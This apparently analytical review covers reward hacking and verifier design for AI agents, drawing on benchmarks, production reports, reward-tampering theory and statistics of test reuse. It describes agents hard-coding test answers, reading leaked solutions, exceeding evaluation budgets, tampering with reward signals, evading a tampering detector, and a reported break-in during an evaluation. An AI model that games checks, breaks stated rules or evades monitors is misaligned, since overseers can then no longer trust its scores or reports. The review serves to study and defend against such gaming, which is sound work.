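Reviewing after a rise in the score worked best on kernels and worst on ALE-Bench. Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason, and a developer couldn't have known the right figure in advance. The choice of model mattered less on kernels, where hacking rates without reviews ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often there but had the largest average gap between visible and hidden improvement.

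The gap between visible and hidden improvement grew with longer optimisation. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a hidden improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The abstract calls these figures hacking rates, but the body describes them as differences between two success rates. The actual hacking rate must be at least as high, because any run that improved only on the hidden evaluation would shrink the difference.

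"Hacking" is a broad label for these results. Suppose a kernel accounts for 5% of a training job and an honest edit makes it run 1.2 times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by less than 1%. If a little timing noise hid that gain, the definition would count the edit as hacking, as it would any kernel that fails to run in the full job. On ALE-Bench, Zhao and colleagues equate hacking with overfitting to the visible cases. The study shows convincingly that visible gains often failed to carry over, but it doesn't separate the reasons.

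### Programs built from parts that don't fit together

In *SpecBench*, agents build whole programs from a written specification. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent can run a visible test suite that mostly tests one feature at a time. A hidden suite tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The reference programs pass both suites, so a single program can satisfy both.

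Zhao and colleagues define their gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, so it is a difference in levels, not gains. Agents begin with stubs (empty functions), so if the stubs pass almost no tests, the difference in levels should be close to the difference in gains.

Visible scores ended near 100% in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. Program length predicts the gap only roughly ($R^2 = 0.21$).

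Some growth of this kind would happen without gaming, since larger programs have more features that must work together. However, models with weaker general ability had larger gaps despite similar visible scores. The simple model with probability $p$ can't explain this, because equal values of $p$ would predict equal hidden scores. The visible suite was therefore missing real differences in quality.

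The lookup-table compiler is the clearest case of gaming. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure chose it because candidates were ranked by visible score. From the first version to the second, the visible score rose by 44 points and the hidden score fell by 43, so the held-out gap is 87 points.

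Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. As a result, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include this 65-point gap in their measure of reward hacking but say the agent wasn't hacking deliberately. Proxy gaming doesn't require intent, but much of the work on the database was real, so it is probably fairer to call the result unfinished than to treat all 65 points as gaming.

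The researchers also changed how the agents searched. One strategy explored a tree of alternative programs. The other two refined a single program step by step, and one of these returned the best version so far. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three. Tree search gave the best hidden score with OpenAI's Codex but the largest gap with the open-source OpenCode. Adding search steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe.

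Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones had mixed effects. On the SQL database task, adding tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, adding such tests increased the gap by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to pass more tests of tightly connected code.

A compiler never tuned on *SpecBench* shows how far the gap between visible and hidden scores depends on what the suites cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, working towards a different and much larger test suite. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the suite used in its development contained only valid ones. That is a real omission, but the gap can't have come from gaming *SpecBench*'s visible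 tests.

### Reports from a production system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automatic prompt optimisation at work, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one case, the optimiser changed the agent's prompt, not the judge's, so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of the judge's preferred terms. This produced an undeserved rise in the pass rate. A second set of contracts marked by the same judge might well have shown a similar rise, since the phrasing would work there too.

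In another example, an agent scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases because files from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers, were still in its workspace. The same agent scored 68.1% (32 cases) in a clean environment. Five other suites showed the same pattern, and clean scores across all six ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. However, the clean environment also removed the agent's tools, so some of the difference could be honest performance that depended on them.

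The perfect score was suspicious because one of the 47 cases had a faulty expected answer. To pass it, the agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now puts a deliberately unpassable case into test suites, so that a score of 100% triggers an investigation.

Errors in the reference answers also did damage. A data-processing bug had marked some contracts as compliant when human reviewers had said they weren't. The agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. An independent measure built on the same faulty labels would have counted the deletion as an improvement.

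Wahi's best evidence of a genuine gain comes from a suite with 81 cases for tuning and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, a held-out gap of only 0.6 points. But 10.5 points is a gain of two cases out of 19, and if the gain had been one case, the gap would have been nearly six points. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, which Wahi says is too few to detect much beyond gross failure.

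These are one author's field reports. The figures come from single runs of one proprietary family of models, on company data that others can't check. The reports show that such failures happen in working systems, but not how often.

### Shortcuts planted in advance

Researchers can plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it, so they don't have to infer gaming from a gap. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced a way to do this automatically and tried it on text games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) then applied the method to 89 command-line tasks.

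Each task's environment contains an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests. Software records any access to these files, so no person or language model has to interpret the agent's behaviour. The researchers ran five agents on every task, with either no warning or one of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | An information leak may exist | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
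|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning to avoid unintended solutions the most realistic condition, because a developer can't warn against a specific weakness that nobody has found yet. This warning roughly halved the rate of shortcut use for four models but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the warning, agents took the shortcut more often on harder tasks, and half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run.

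The paper calls its rates a lower bound on reward hacking, since agents may also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. That is right if every access counts as hacking, but the monitor detects only reading, not whether the agent gained anything by it or believed it was breaking a rule. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The rates could therefore overstate proxy gaming in some runs and understate it in others.

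Hacking rates from one benchmark don't transfer to another either. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, and recorded hacking on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, the rate was at most 2%. GLM-5.2 took the planted shortcut most often of the four but hacked least on ImpossibleBench.

Researchers can also create a held-out gap with a known cause by planting a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small data sets and asked them to make predictions. In two of the three tasks, the public test items were closely related to the training items, so an agent could look up answers instead of learning the general pattern. A hidden test had no such related items. In the third task, the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn.

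Language-model judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. On the two tasks with a pattern to learn, the typical prediction error in the runs classed as hacking was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher in the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so Prasad and colleagues treat this as a consistency check rather than independent confirmation. About 72% of the runs classed as clean also did slightly worse on the hidden test, so small gaps of this kind are evidently normal even without reward hacking.

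### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, covers a wider range of work, from mathematics and software to creative writing and board games. The context of each task, such as a job interview, makes it clear that the agent should do its own work. In most categories, the environment contains a clue that leads to something like a reference answer or a competitor's submission. Opening that material counts as cheating, but finding the clue doesn't. A language model or an automatic classifier labels each run, and failed attempts can also count as cheating.

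The overall score is an equally weighted average of ten category scores. In September 2026 it ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39%, Claude Fable 5.1 46%, GPT-6 Astra 47%, Kimi K3 70% and GPT-6 Sol 72%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 75%. A model's results can differ widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cheated in 2% of board games but in every professional knowledge-work task. One category, which measures whether an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's views, uses a continuous score, so the overall figure isn't strictly a percentage of runs.

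Wording greatly affected the results. Adding "Don't cheat!" reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. In a separate chess experiment, the original prompt asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess programs, and GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine in 90% of games. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their ability against other players, that share fell to 15%.

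*CheatBench* measures a tendency to cheat under pressure, not how far a score overstates true value. In several tasks, the checker can't recognise good work. The jigsaw-counting checker accepts only a planted number and rejects the correct count, and the protein-design checker accepts only planted sequences. An honest agent therefore keeps failing while a shortcut is available. This is a reasonable way to provoke cheating, but agents may cheat much less in ordinary work.

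Phan and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a sign of trustworthiness, because it shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* did this when it described Claude Opus 5.5 as the most trustworthy model based on its score.

### How to count a run that cheated

An agent's measured success rate depends on how runs with detected cheating are scored. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 50 honestly and passes another 20 by cheating. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 62.5% if they are excluded, and 70% if they count as passes.

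Whether cheating counts as success or failure can matter far more when the result is a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. Suppose a model's success rate falls by five percentage points each time the task length doubles, and counting cheating as success raises every rate by 20 points. Those 20 points offset four doublings, so the horizon becomes 16 times as long, for example 160 hours instead of 10.

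None of the three treatments shows how well the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks properly. Leaving the runs out probably overstates it, because agents tend to cheat on harder tasks, which leaves an easier set. Counting cheating as success mixes the ability to do the work with the ability to get around the test. A developer who reports only one of these numbers should at least say which treatment produced it.

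### What the studies leave open about several levers

Most of these benchmarks compare finished products, which differ in weights, harness and training at once. *SpecBench* and the earlier study of code optimisation measure the effects of longer search, but the agents' weights stay fixed. In the vocabulary case from Wahi's work, the optimiser changed only a prompt, and the experiment with a leaky and a strict evaluator trained only weights.

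A few comparisons hold the weights fixed and swap the harness. On *CheatBench*, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its maker's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. For the other five models, the change was between −2.5 and +11.5 points. Prasad and colleagues made a similar swap for two models and found no significant effect. A harness can evidently make a large difference to how often the same model cheats, but nobody had tuned these harnesses against the benchmark used, so the comparisons don't show what tuning would do.

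One study that tuned a harness found less gaming afterwards. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness and selected versions by a numerical grade. The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU-kernel tasks that were not used in the selection. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a later version and 32% for a still later one, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. These results show that tuning a harness on a score doesn't necessarily make an agent more inclined to game other scores, but they don't show which rewrites were responsible.

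To test whether two levers make gaming worse together, researchers would need runs that tune the harness alone, the weights alone and both. Each lever would need as much tuning in the joint run as it received alone. Researchers would also need an independent measure that doesn't share the evaluator's errors. They would have direct evidence of coupled gaming if the held-out gap from tuning both levers clearly exceeded the sum of the gaps from tuning each one, and inspection traced the excess to the evaluator's errors.

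## What it means for a verifier to stand outside the system

A verifier can be external to a system in at least five ways, each a different kind of separation. For each kind, the table shows a route to an undeserved pass that the separation closes to the repair agent and some routes that it leaves open.

| The system does not... | Route it closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| alter the verifier | Rewriting a test so that it always passes | Copying the expected outputs; supplying misleading evidence |
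| read its answers or code | Storing the expected outputs in the patch | Finding a gap by trial and error; recalling a published fix |
| choose the evidence | Submitting only the logs of favourable runs | Writing a patch that exploits a gap in the tests |
| train together with it | Teaching the verifier to accept the agent's habitual mistakes | Making mistakes that both learned from similar data |
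| override its verdict | Counting a rejected patch as a success | Submitting any wrong patch that the verifier accepts |

An agent can't change a test suite on a locked server, but it can copy the answers if the suite's code is public. Even a secret suite can give a false result if the agent supplies the log that the suite checks.

### Altering the verifier or its input

Even widely used benchmarks have let agents alter the verification. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests in a software container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output.

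Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an agent that maximises reward has a reason to tamper with how that reward is determined. They distinguish two forms of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that updates this program. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the program receives without changing the program itself.

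Both appear in a small grid world where an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, and the reward function counts them.

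Everitt and colleagues propose changing what the agent maximises, so that tampering no longer helps it. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force then. At time $k$, an ordinary agent tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

Its actions can change $\Theta_t$, so it may gain by tampering. In "current-RF optimization", the agent instead maximises

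$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

which means it evaluates every future state with the reward function it has now. A repair agent of this kind would gain nothing by planning to rewrite the tests, because it would evaluate the plan with the present tests, and its patch would still fail them.

An agent that foresees that a changed reward function would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the present one, even if that one is wrong. In a grid world where the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks, such an agent avoids the user who would correct it. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent loses this reason if it plans as though its present reward function will guide all its future actions. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it collects diamonds as intended. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions,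 and that reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself.

One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens can still keep track of where the real ones are. But this works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

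Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, so they focus on incentives. However, they leave open how to specify a good reward function. An agent that evaluates its plans with the current tests still has a reason to write a patch that stores the expected outputs, because that patch passes those tests.

### Decoupled approval

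Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove the incentive differently. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate how desirable the other would be, considering its long-term consequences. Training then uses the rating to make the rated action more or less probable.

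Suppose the supervisor gives an honest action 1 point and a tampering action 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 points to the next recorded rating. If the agent always asks the supervisor about the action it takes, tampering earns 10 points and honesty earns 1, so training favours tampering.

Now suppose the agent asks about a separately drawn action and its policy picks each action half the time. The rating then includes the extra 10 points half the time, whichever action the agent asked about. The honest action gets an average rating of 6 and the tampering action gets 5, so the honest action keeps its one-point lead.

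The general proof works the same way. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true rating, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The expected training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

The second term separates into a product because $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Tampering therefore makes the updates noisier without pushing them in any direction.

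The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering raised the ratings of only certain actions, training could favour those actions. If it replaced every rating with the same number, the agent would have nothing to learn from. The proof also assumes that the supervisor understands the consequences of actions well enough to rate them accurately.

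Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. Where they used two learning algorithms, the table gives results for both. An agent trained on a secure reward signal, which tampering couldn't affect, serves as a reference.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
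|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Secure reward signal | 6% | 14.8 |

Using approval, even without decoupling, accounted for most of the reduction in tampering. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper, although it still takes those it comes across. Decoupling then removed at least half of the remaining tampering. The ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human supervisors.

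Decoupled approval protects the supervisor's ratings from tampering but doesn't correct mistakes in them. If the supervisor approves of patches that hard-code the expected outputs, the agent learns to write such patches.

### Reading the answers

An agent that can't change the expected answers may still be able to read them. Developers can forbid this in the prompt or block access to the files. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a coding agent improves another agent's harness. The system normally restricts which files the coding agent can open and refuses further evaluations once a budget runs out. They also tested it with only a written rule.

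For this test, the researchers ran Claude Code without those controls and asked it to improve an agent that answers difficult science questions. The instructions forbade looking at test questions or answers and allowed eight evaluations on the training questions. A language-model judge flagged ten violations in a transcript with 258 messages from the coding agent. Four were for displaying test questions with their answers, and six were for exceeding the evaluation budget.

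The ten flags represent fewer than ten separate acts. Two of the four flags for test data were for a command and its output, and all six budget flags were for the same overrun. By its own count, the coding agent had used nine evaluations instead of eight, which it excused by treating a repeated run as shared. The agent may not have benefited from the answers. But one run is enough to show that a capable agent can break an explicit rule during an otherwise ordinary task.

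Ursekar and colleagues argue that VeRO's access controls would have prevented both kinds of violation. They infer this from the design, since they didn't repeat the run with the controls in place. The inference is plausible because a program that blocks a ninth evaluation doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But the controls cover only the routes their designers anticipated. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser could hard-code answers from public copies of a benchmark, which VeRO doesn't guard against.

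*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well language models improve harnesses, separates the parts more thoroughly. The model that proposes edits, called the evolver, works inside its own fixed harness. A different model, the policy, carries out the tasks in a separate sandbox, using the harness the evolver edits. The policy's weights never change, and the benchmarks that supplied the tasks also provide the scoring.

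The evolver can study results, logs and diagnostic feedback from 160 validation tasks. Another 448 tasks stay hidden until the final harness is frozen. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score on the hidden tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a human-built harness. Storing the answers to the validation tasks could not have produced that gain.

The design protects less against scoring errors. All five source benchmarks rely at least partly on language models as judges, and the hidden tasks use the same scoring methods, so a harness that exploits a judge's preferences could score higher on the hidden tasks too.

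### Choosing the evidence

A verifier can only judge the evidence it receives. In *Veritas*, a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports cancelling a booking but didn't. The agent's log supports the false claim, but the booking database shows that the booking was never cancelled. Veritas therefore instructs the model writing a verifier to compare the environment before and after the task wherever possible, and to use the log only for things this comparison can't show.

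Selecting evidence can also mislead a verifier, even when every piece of evidence is genuine. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, studied this in systems that search for the equations governing simulated physical processes. Their verifier tries combinations of terms from a library of candidates, then identifies an equation, reports that the library lacks a necessary term, or gives no verdict.

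The verifier receives only a numerical summary of the simulation, calculated by multiplying the data by a set of known functions and adding up the results at a limited number of time points. If some of these functions oscillate quickly and there are too few time points, the totals are inaccurate, and the verifier can mistake numerical error for missing physics.

Oikonomou and Raonic fixed the data, library and verifier, and let the agent choose only which of twelve permitted summaries to submit. The score gave 10 points for a definite verdict, plus a margin of up to 1 point for identifying an equation or up to 4 for rejecting the library. In one case, a summary with 25 time samples led to the correct equation and scored 10.87, while one with seven samples led to a false rejection and scored 13.77.

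The table compares three ways of choosing the summary. The main set has 1,800 cases, and the second has 900 based on PDEBench, a collection of physics simulations. "Four-summary agreement" gives a verdict only if four prescribed summaries all lead to the same verdict.

| Cases and method | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main set, highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Main set, four-summary agreement | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |
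| Main set, fixed detailed summary | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| PDEBench, highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 |
| PDEBench, four-summary agreement | 645 | 0 | 255 |
| PDEBench, fixed detailed summary | 900 | 0 | 0 |

In the main set, choosing the highest score rejected the library in every case, which was right only for the 300 cases where a term was missing. On PDEBench, the verifier mostly made the opposite error, accepting 69 equations that lacked a diffusion term.

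The scoring formula contributed heavily to the errors in the main set because it gave more credit for rejections. When Oikonomou and Raonic retuned its constants on a separate set of 180 cases, the best version produced 13 errors. But if a developer had fixed the summary in advance, the flawed formula couldn't have changed any verdict, because the agent would have had nothing left to choose. Requiring agreement also reduced errors, though on PDEBench it withheld 255 verdicts that the fixed detailed summary got right.

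Three Claude models also chose summaries. Among 180 cases where the library was complete, their choices led to 2 to 7 wrong verdicts when they were prompted for accuracy, and 102 to 174 when they were prompted for the highest score. The models could often recognise the bad summaries. In separate prompts, Opus 4.8 ranked the most harmful summary as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. When asked to report missing physics, it chose that summary in 175 of the 188. These were single choices from a fixed menu, so they don't show what an agent would do if it could construct its own evidence.

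### Training together and overriding the verdict

A verifier trained on a system's output can inherit the system's mistakes. Suppose a developer trains a verifier on a repair agent's patches that have already passed, including some wrong ones. The verifier may learn to accept those mistakes and then reward the agent for repeating them. Keeping the verifier out of this loop stops the two from reinforcing each other's mistakes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. A verifier that never changes also can't learn to recognise new exploits, so developers may need to revise it between rounds of tuning.

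A verdict must also affect what happens next. The clearest failure is a system that submits rejected patches anyway, but a verdict can also fail to affect the outcome, less visibly, when it is one term in a larger score. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) found this in their own system in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*

Their agent designs machine-learning models and justifies its choices with claims, such as that a certain feature of the data is important. The verifier checks each claim by changing the design to contradict it, for example by removing the feature and retraining the model. If accuracy drops, the claim had some basis. The verifier's score is roughly the average drop over all the claims, and the search maximises accuracy plus a weight $\lambda$ times this score.

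On a credit-scoring task, the developers set the weight to 0.1, which the system scaled to 0.088. Another rule reduced the weight depending on the design's accuracy, so the average weight applied was only 0.030. To measure how much the verifier could influence the search, Lee and colleagues divided its average contribution to the score by the standard deviation of accuracy across designs. The result was between 0.007 and 0.089 on six tasks, so the verifier had very little influence. If the agent hadn't gamed the verifier under these conditions, that would be almost no evidence that the verifier could withstand optimisation.

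The verifier also relies on evidence the agent chooses, because the agent decides which claims to make. Suppose the agent makes eight claims, and contradicting four of them lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points each, while contradicting the other four has no effect. The average drop is 1 point. Leaving out the four claims that have no effect raises the average to 2 points, which doubles the agent's verifier score without improving the design. The version that Lee and colleagues ran groups some claims together, so this wouldn't always work there.

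Lee and colleagues then raised the weight until the verifier's influence was more than 40 times the spread in accuracy. The search still didn't lead the agent to make fewer claims, although the agent did so when instructed. They don't treat this as evidence that the verifier is robust, because the runs were short and the feedback didn't include the number of claims.

Letting the agent test claims before submitting them had a clearer effect. On four of the six tasks, the agent made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. Scores on held-out data also fell, though the way the verifier scores small designs may explain part of the decline. Without altering anything, the agent made its explanations look better supported by querying the verifier and choosing which claims to submit.

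### Why separation doesn't prevent gaming

The case for external verifiers can be set out as an argument:

1. A score can rise because the system does better work, because of luck, because the system interferes with the evaluator, or because it exploits something the evaluator omits or misjudges.
2. The system can't interfere with a verifier that stands outside it.
3. A system that can't inspect the verifier can't exploit its omissions and misjudgements.
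4. Apart from luck, a rising score from an external verifier therefore means better work.

The first premise seems right. The second is true only while the barriers work. One failed in July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

The third premise is false, because an optimiser can exploit an error without knowing that it exists. Suppose the calendar program's tests run on a separate machine that the repair agent can't access. The agent has never seen the tests and doesn't choose which files they run on. People wrote the tests before anyone trained the agent, and every verdict is final. If the tests cover only 29 February 2024, a patch that works for that date alone will pass. Training by reward makes this patch more probable, just as it would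 a correct one. The verifier is outside the system in all five senses, but the optimiser still games it because it optimises the score.

Errors of this kind can survive careful review. Developers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests before its release. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches, according to Zhang and colleagues in *Veritas*.

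Separation is still useful because finding a gap by trial and error usually takes longer than reading the tests, and an agent that finds a shortcut by chance may never use it often enough for training to reinforce it. Separation also makes an unexpected rise in the score easier to investigate, since the developer can rule out interference and look for errors in the tests. But hidden tests offer less protection the more they are used, because every reported score reveals a little about them.

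### How search changes the meaning of a pass

The damage from a verifier's errors depends on two rates. The true-acceptance rate $\beta$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and the false-acceptance rate $\alpha$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses Bayes' rule to show how a pass changes the odds that an answer is correct:

$$\text{odds after a pass}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

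Suppose half of the repair agent's patches are correct, so the odds before checking are even. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 18, and an accepted patch is correct with probability 18/19, or about 95%. If search raises the false-acceptance rate to 60%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability falls to 60%.

The false-acceptance rate depends on which wrong answers the system produces, so it can change even if the verifier doesn't. Suppose the tests accept every patch that hard-codes the expected outputs and reject every other wrong patch. If 5% of the agent's wrong patches hard-code the outputs, the false-acceptance rate is 5%. If tuning raises that share to 60%, the rate rises to 60% too.

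Tuning raises the agent's pass rate from $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.05=47.5\%$ to $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6=75\%$. This would look like progress, although exactly half of the agent's patches are correct both before and after tuning.

If tuning also makes more patches correct, that offsets some of the loss. But at a false-acceptance rate of 60%, about 92% of all patches checked would have to be correct for a pass to give 95% confidence again. Unlike drawing more samples from an unchanged agent, tuning can also change the mix of wrong patches.

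Uesato and colleagues observed a similar change in their apple-collecting experiment. They trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering by an agent that hadn't been trained against it. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector raised an alarm. That agent eventually learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes. Nothing in the first test had indicated that detection would get worse.

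Aksu also shows that several verifiers can give much more confidence than one if their errors are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones. If two such verifiers have the original rates, passing both multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by $18^2=324$, raising the probability to about 99.7%.

That calculation fails if both verifiers accept the same wrong patches. Suppose each accepts every patch that stores the expected outputs and rejects every other wrong patch. The second verifier then catches none of the mistakes that got past the first, but it still rejects a tenth of the correct patches, so the confidence in a patch that passes both is about 94%, slightly lower than with one verifier. Two test suites based on the same incomplete bug report could easily have this problem, even if they run on different machines and the agent can't see either one.

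A false acceptance rate measured before tuning may reflect kinds of mistakes that the system no longer makes. Developers who want to know what a pass means after tuning therefore need to measure the rate again on the tuned system's output, for instance by applying a stronger check to a sample of accepted patches.

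## How a fixed test loses value when it is reused

Each score from a hidden test reveals some information about its items. If a new harness scores 71% and the old one 70%, the loop keeps the new one, and that decision depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. The next harness builds on that decision. After hundreds of rounds, the system may suit those items better than it suits the task, even though nobody has seen them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports as a slow information leak and gives the example of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

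### Recovering the answers from the scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much scores alone can reveal. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no questions, and an attacker can submit lists of answers and see the score of each list:

1. Submit 500 lists of random answers.
2. Discard every list that scores 50% or less.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

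The remaining lists beat chance by only about 1.8 points on average, but the majority vote combines these small advantages into a final list that should score about 71%. The attacker still knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. The undeserved gain from $k$ submissions on $n$ questions grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ until it nears its ceiling.

Developers rarely overfit to a fixed test on purpose. But a loop that merges every harness edit that raises the score accumulates many small gains, some of which exist only on the test items.

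### Luck in choosing the best variant

Choosing once is enough to inflate a score. Suppose a test has 500 items and every variant of an agent has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of a measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx0.0205,$$

or 2.05 percentage points. A single variant is about as likely to score too high as too low. If the developer tests 30 variants and keeps the best, the winner's score is on average about 2.04 standard errors too high, so it looks 4.2 points better than it is.

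Tuning a second lever multiplies the number of candidates. Thirty harnesses and 30 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) make 900 pairs. If every pair has a true score of 70%, the best one would still score about 76.6% on the test, and the developer would report a result about 6.6 points too high.

These figures assume that the variants' scores are independent. Real variants answer the same items and share many mistakes, which reduces the effect. If every two scores have a correlation of 0.75, the 6.6 points shrink to 3.3. The size of the reduction also depends on the pattern of correlation. If the chance error in a pair's score is the sum of equal contributions from its harness and its checkpoint, the best pair still scores 5.9 points too high. A developer who tunes the levers one at a time would find that pair with about 60 tests instead of 900.

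New items remove this luck, so the winner's expected score on 500 of them is 70% again. But new items don't fix a flaw in the scoring rule, such as the grader's error in the parser example. Statistical methods for reusing a test don't fix it either, because they address only luck and overfitting.

### When each question depends on earlier answers

If a developer chooses all $k$ variants before anyone uses the test, standard statistics can allow for the number of comparisons. The probability that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

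$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 900 variants and 500 test items, we can be 95% confident that every score is within 10.2 points of that variant's true accuracy. Testing ten thousand times as many variants would raise the margin only to 14.0 points.

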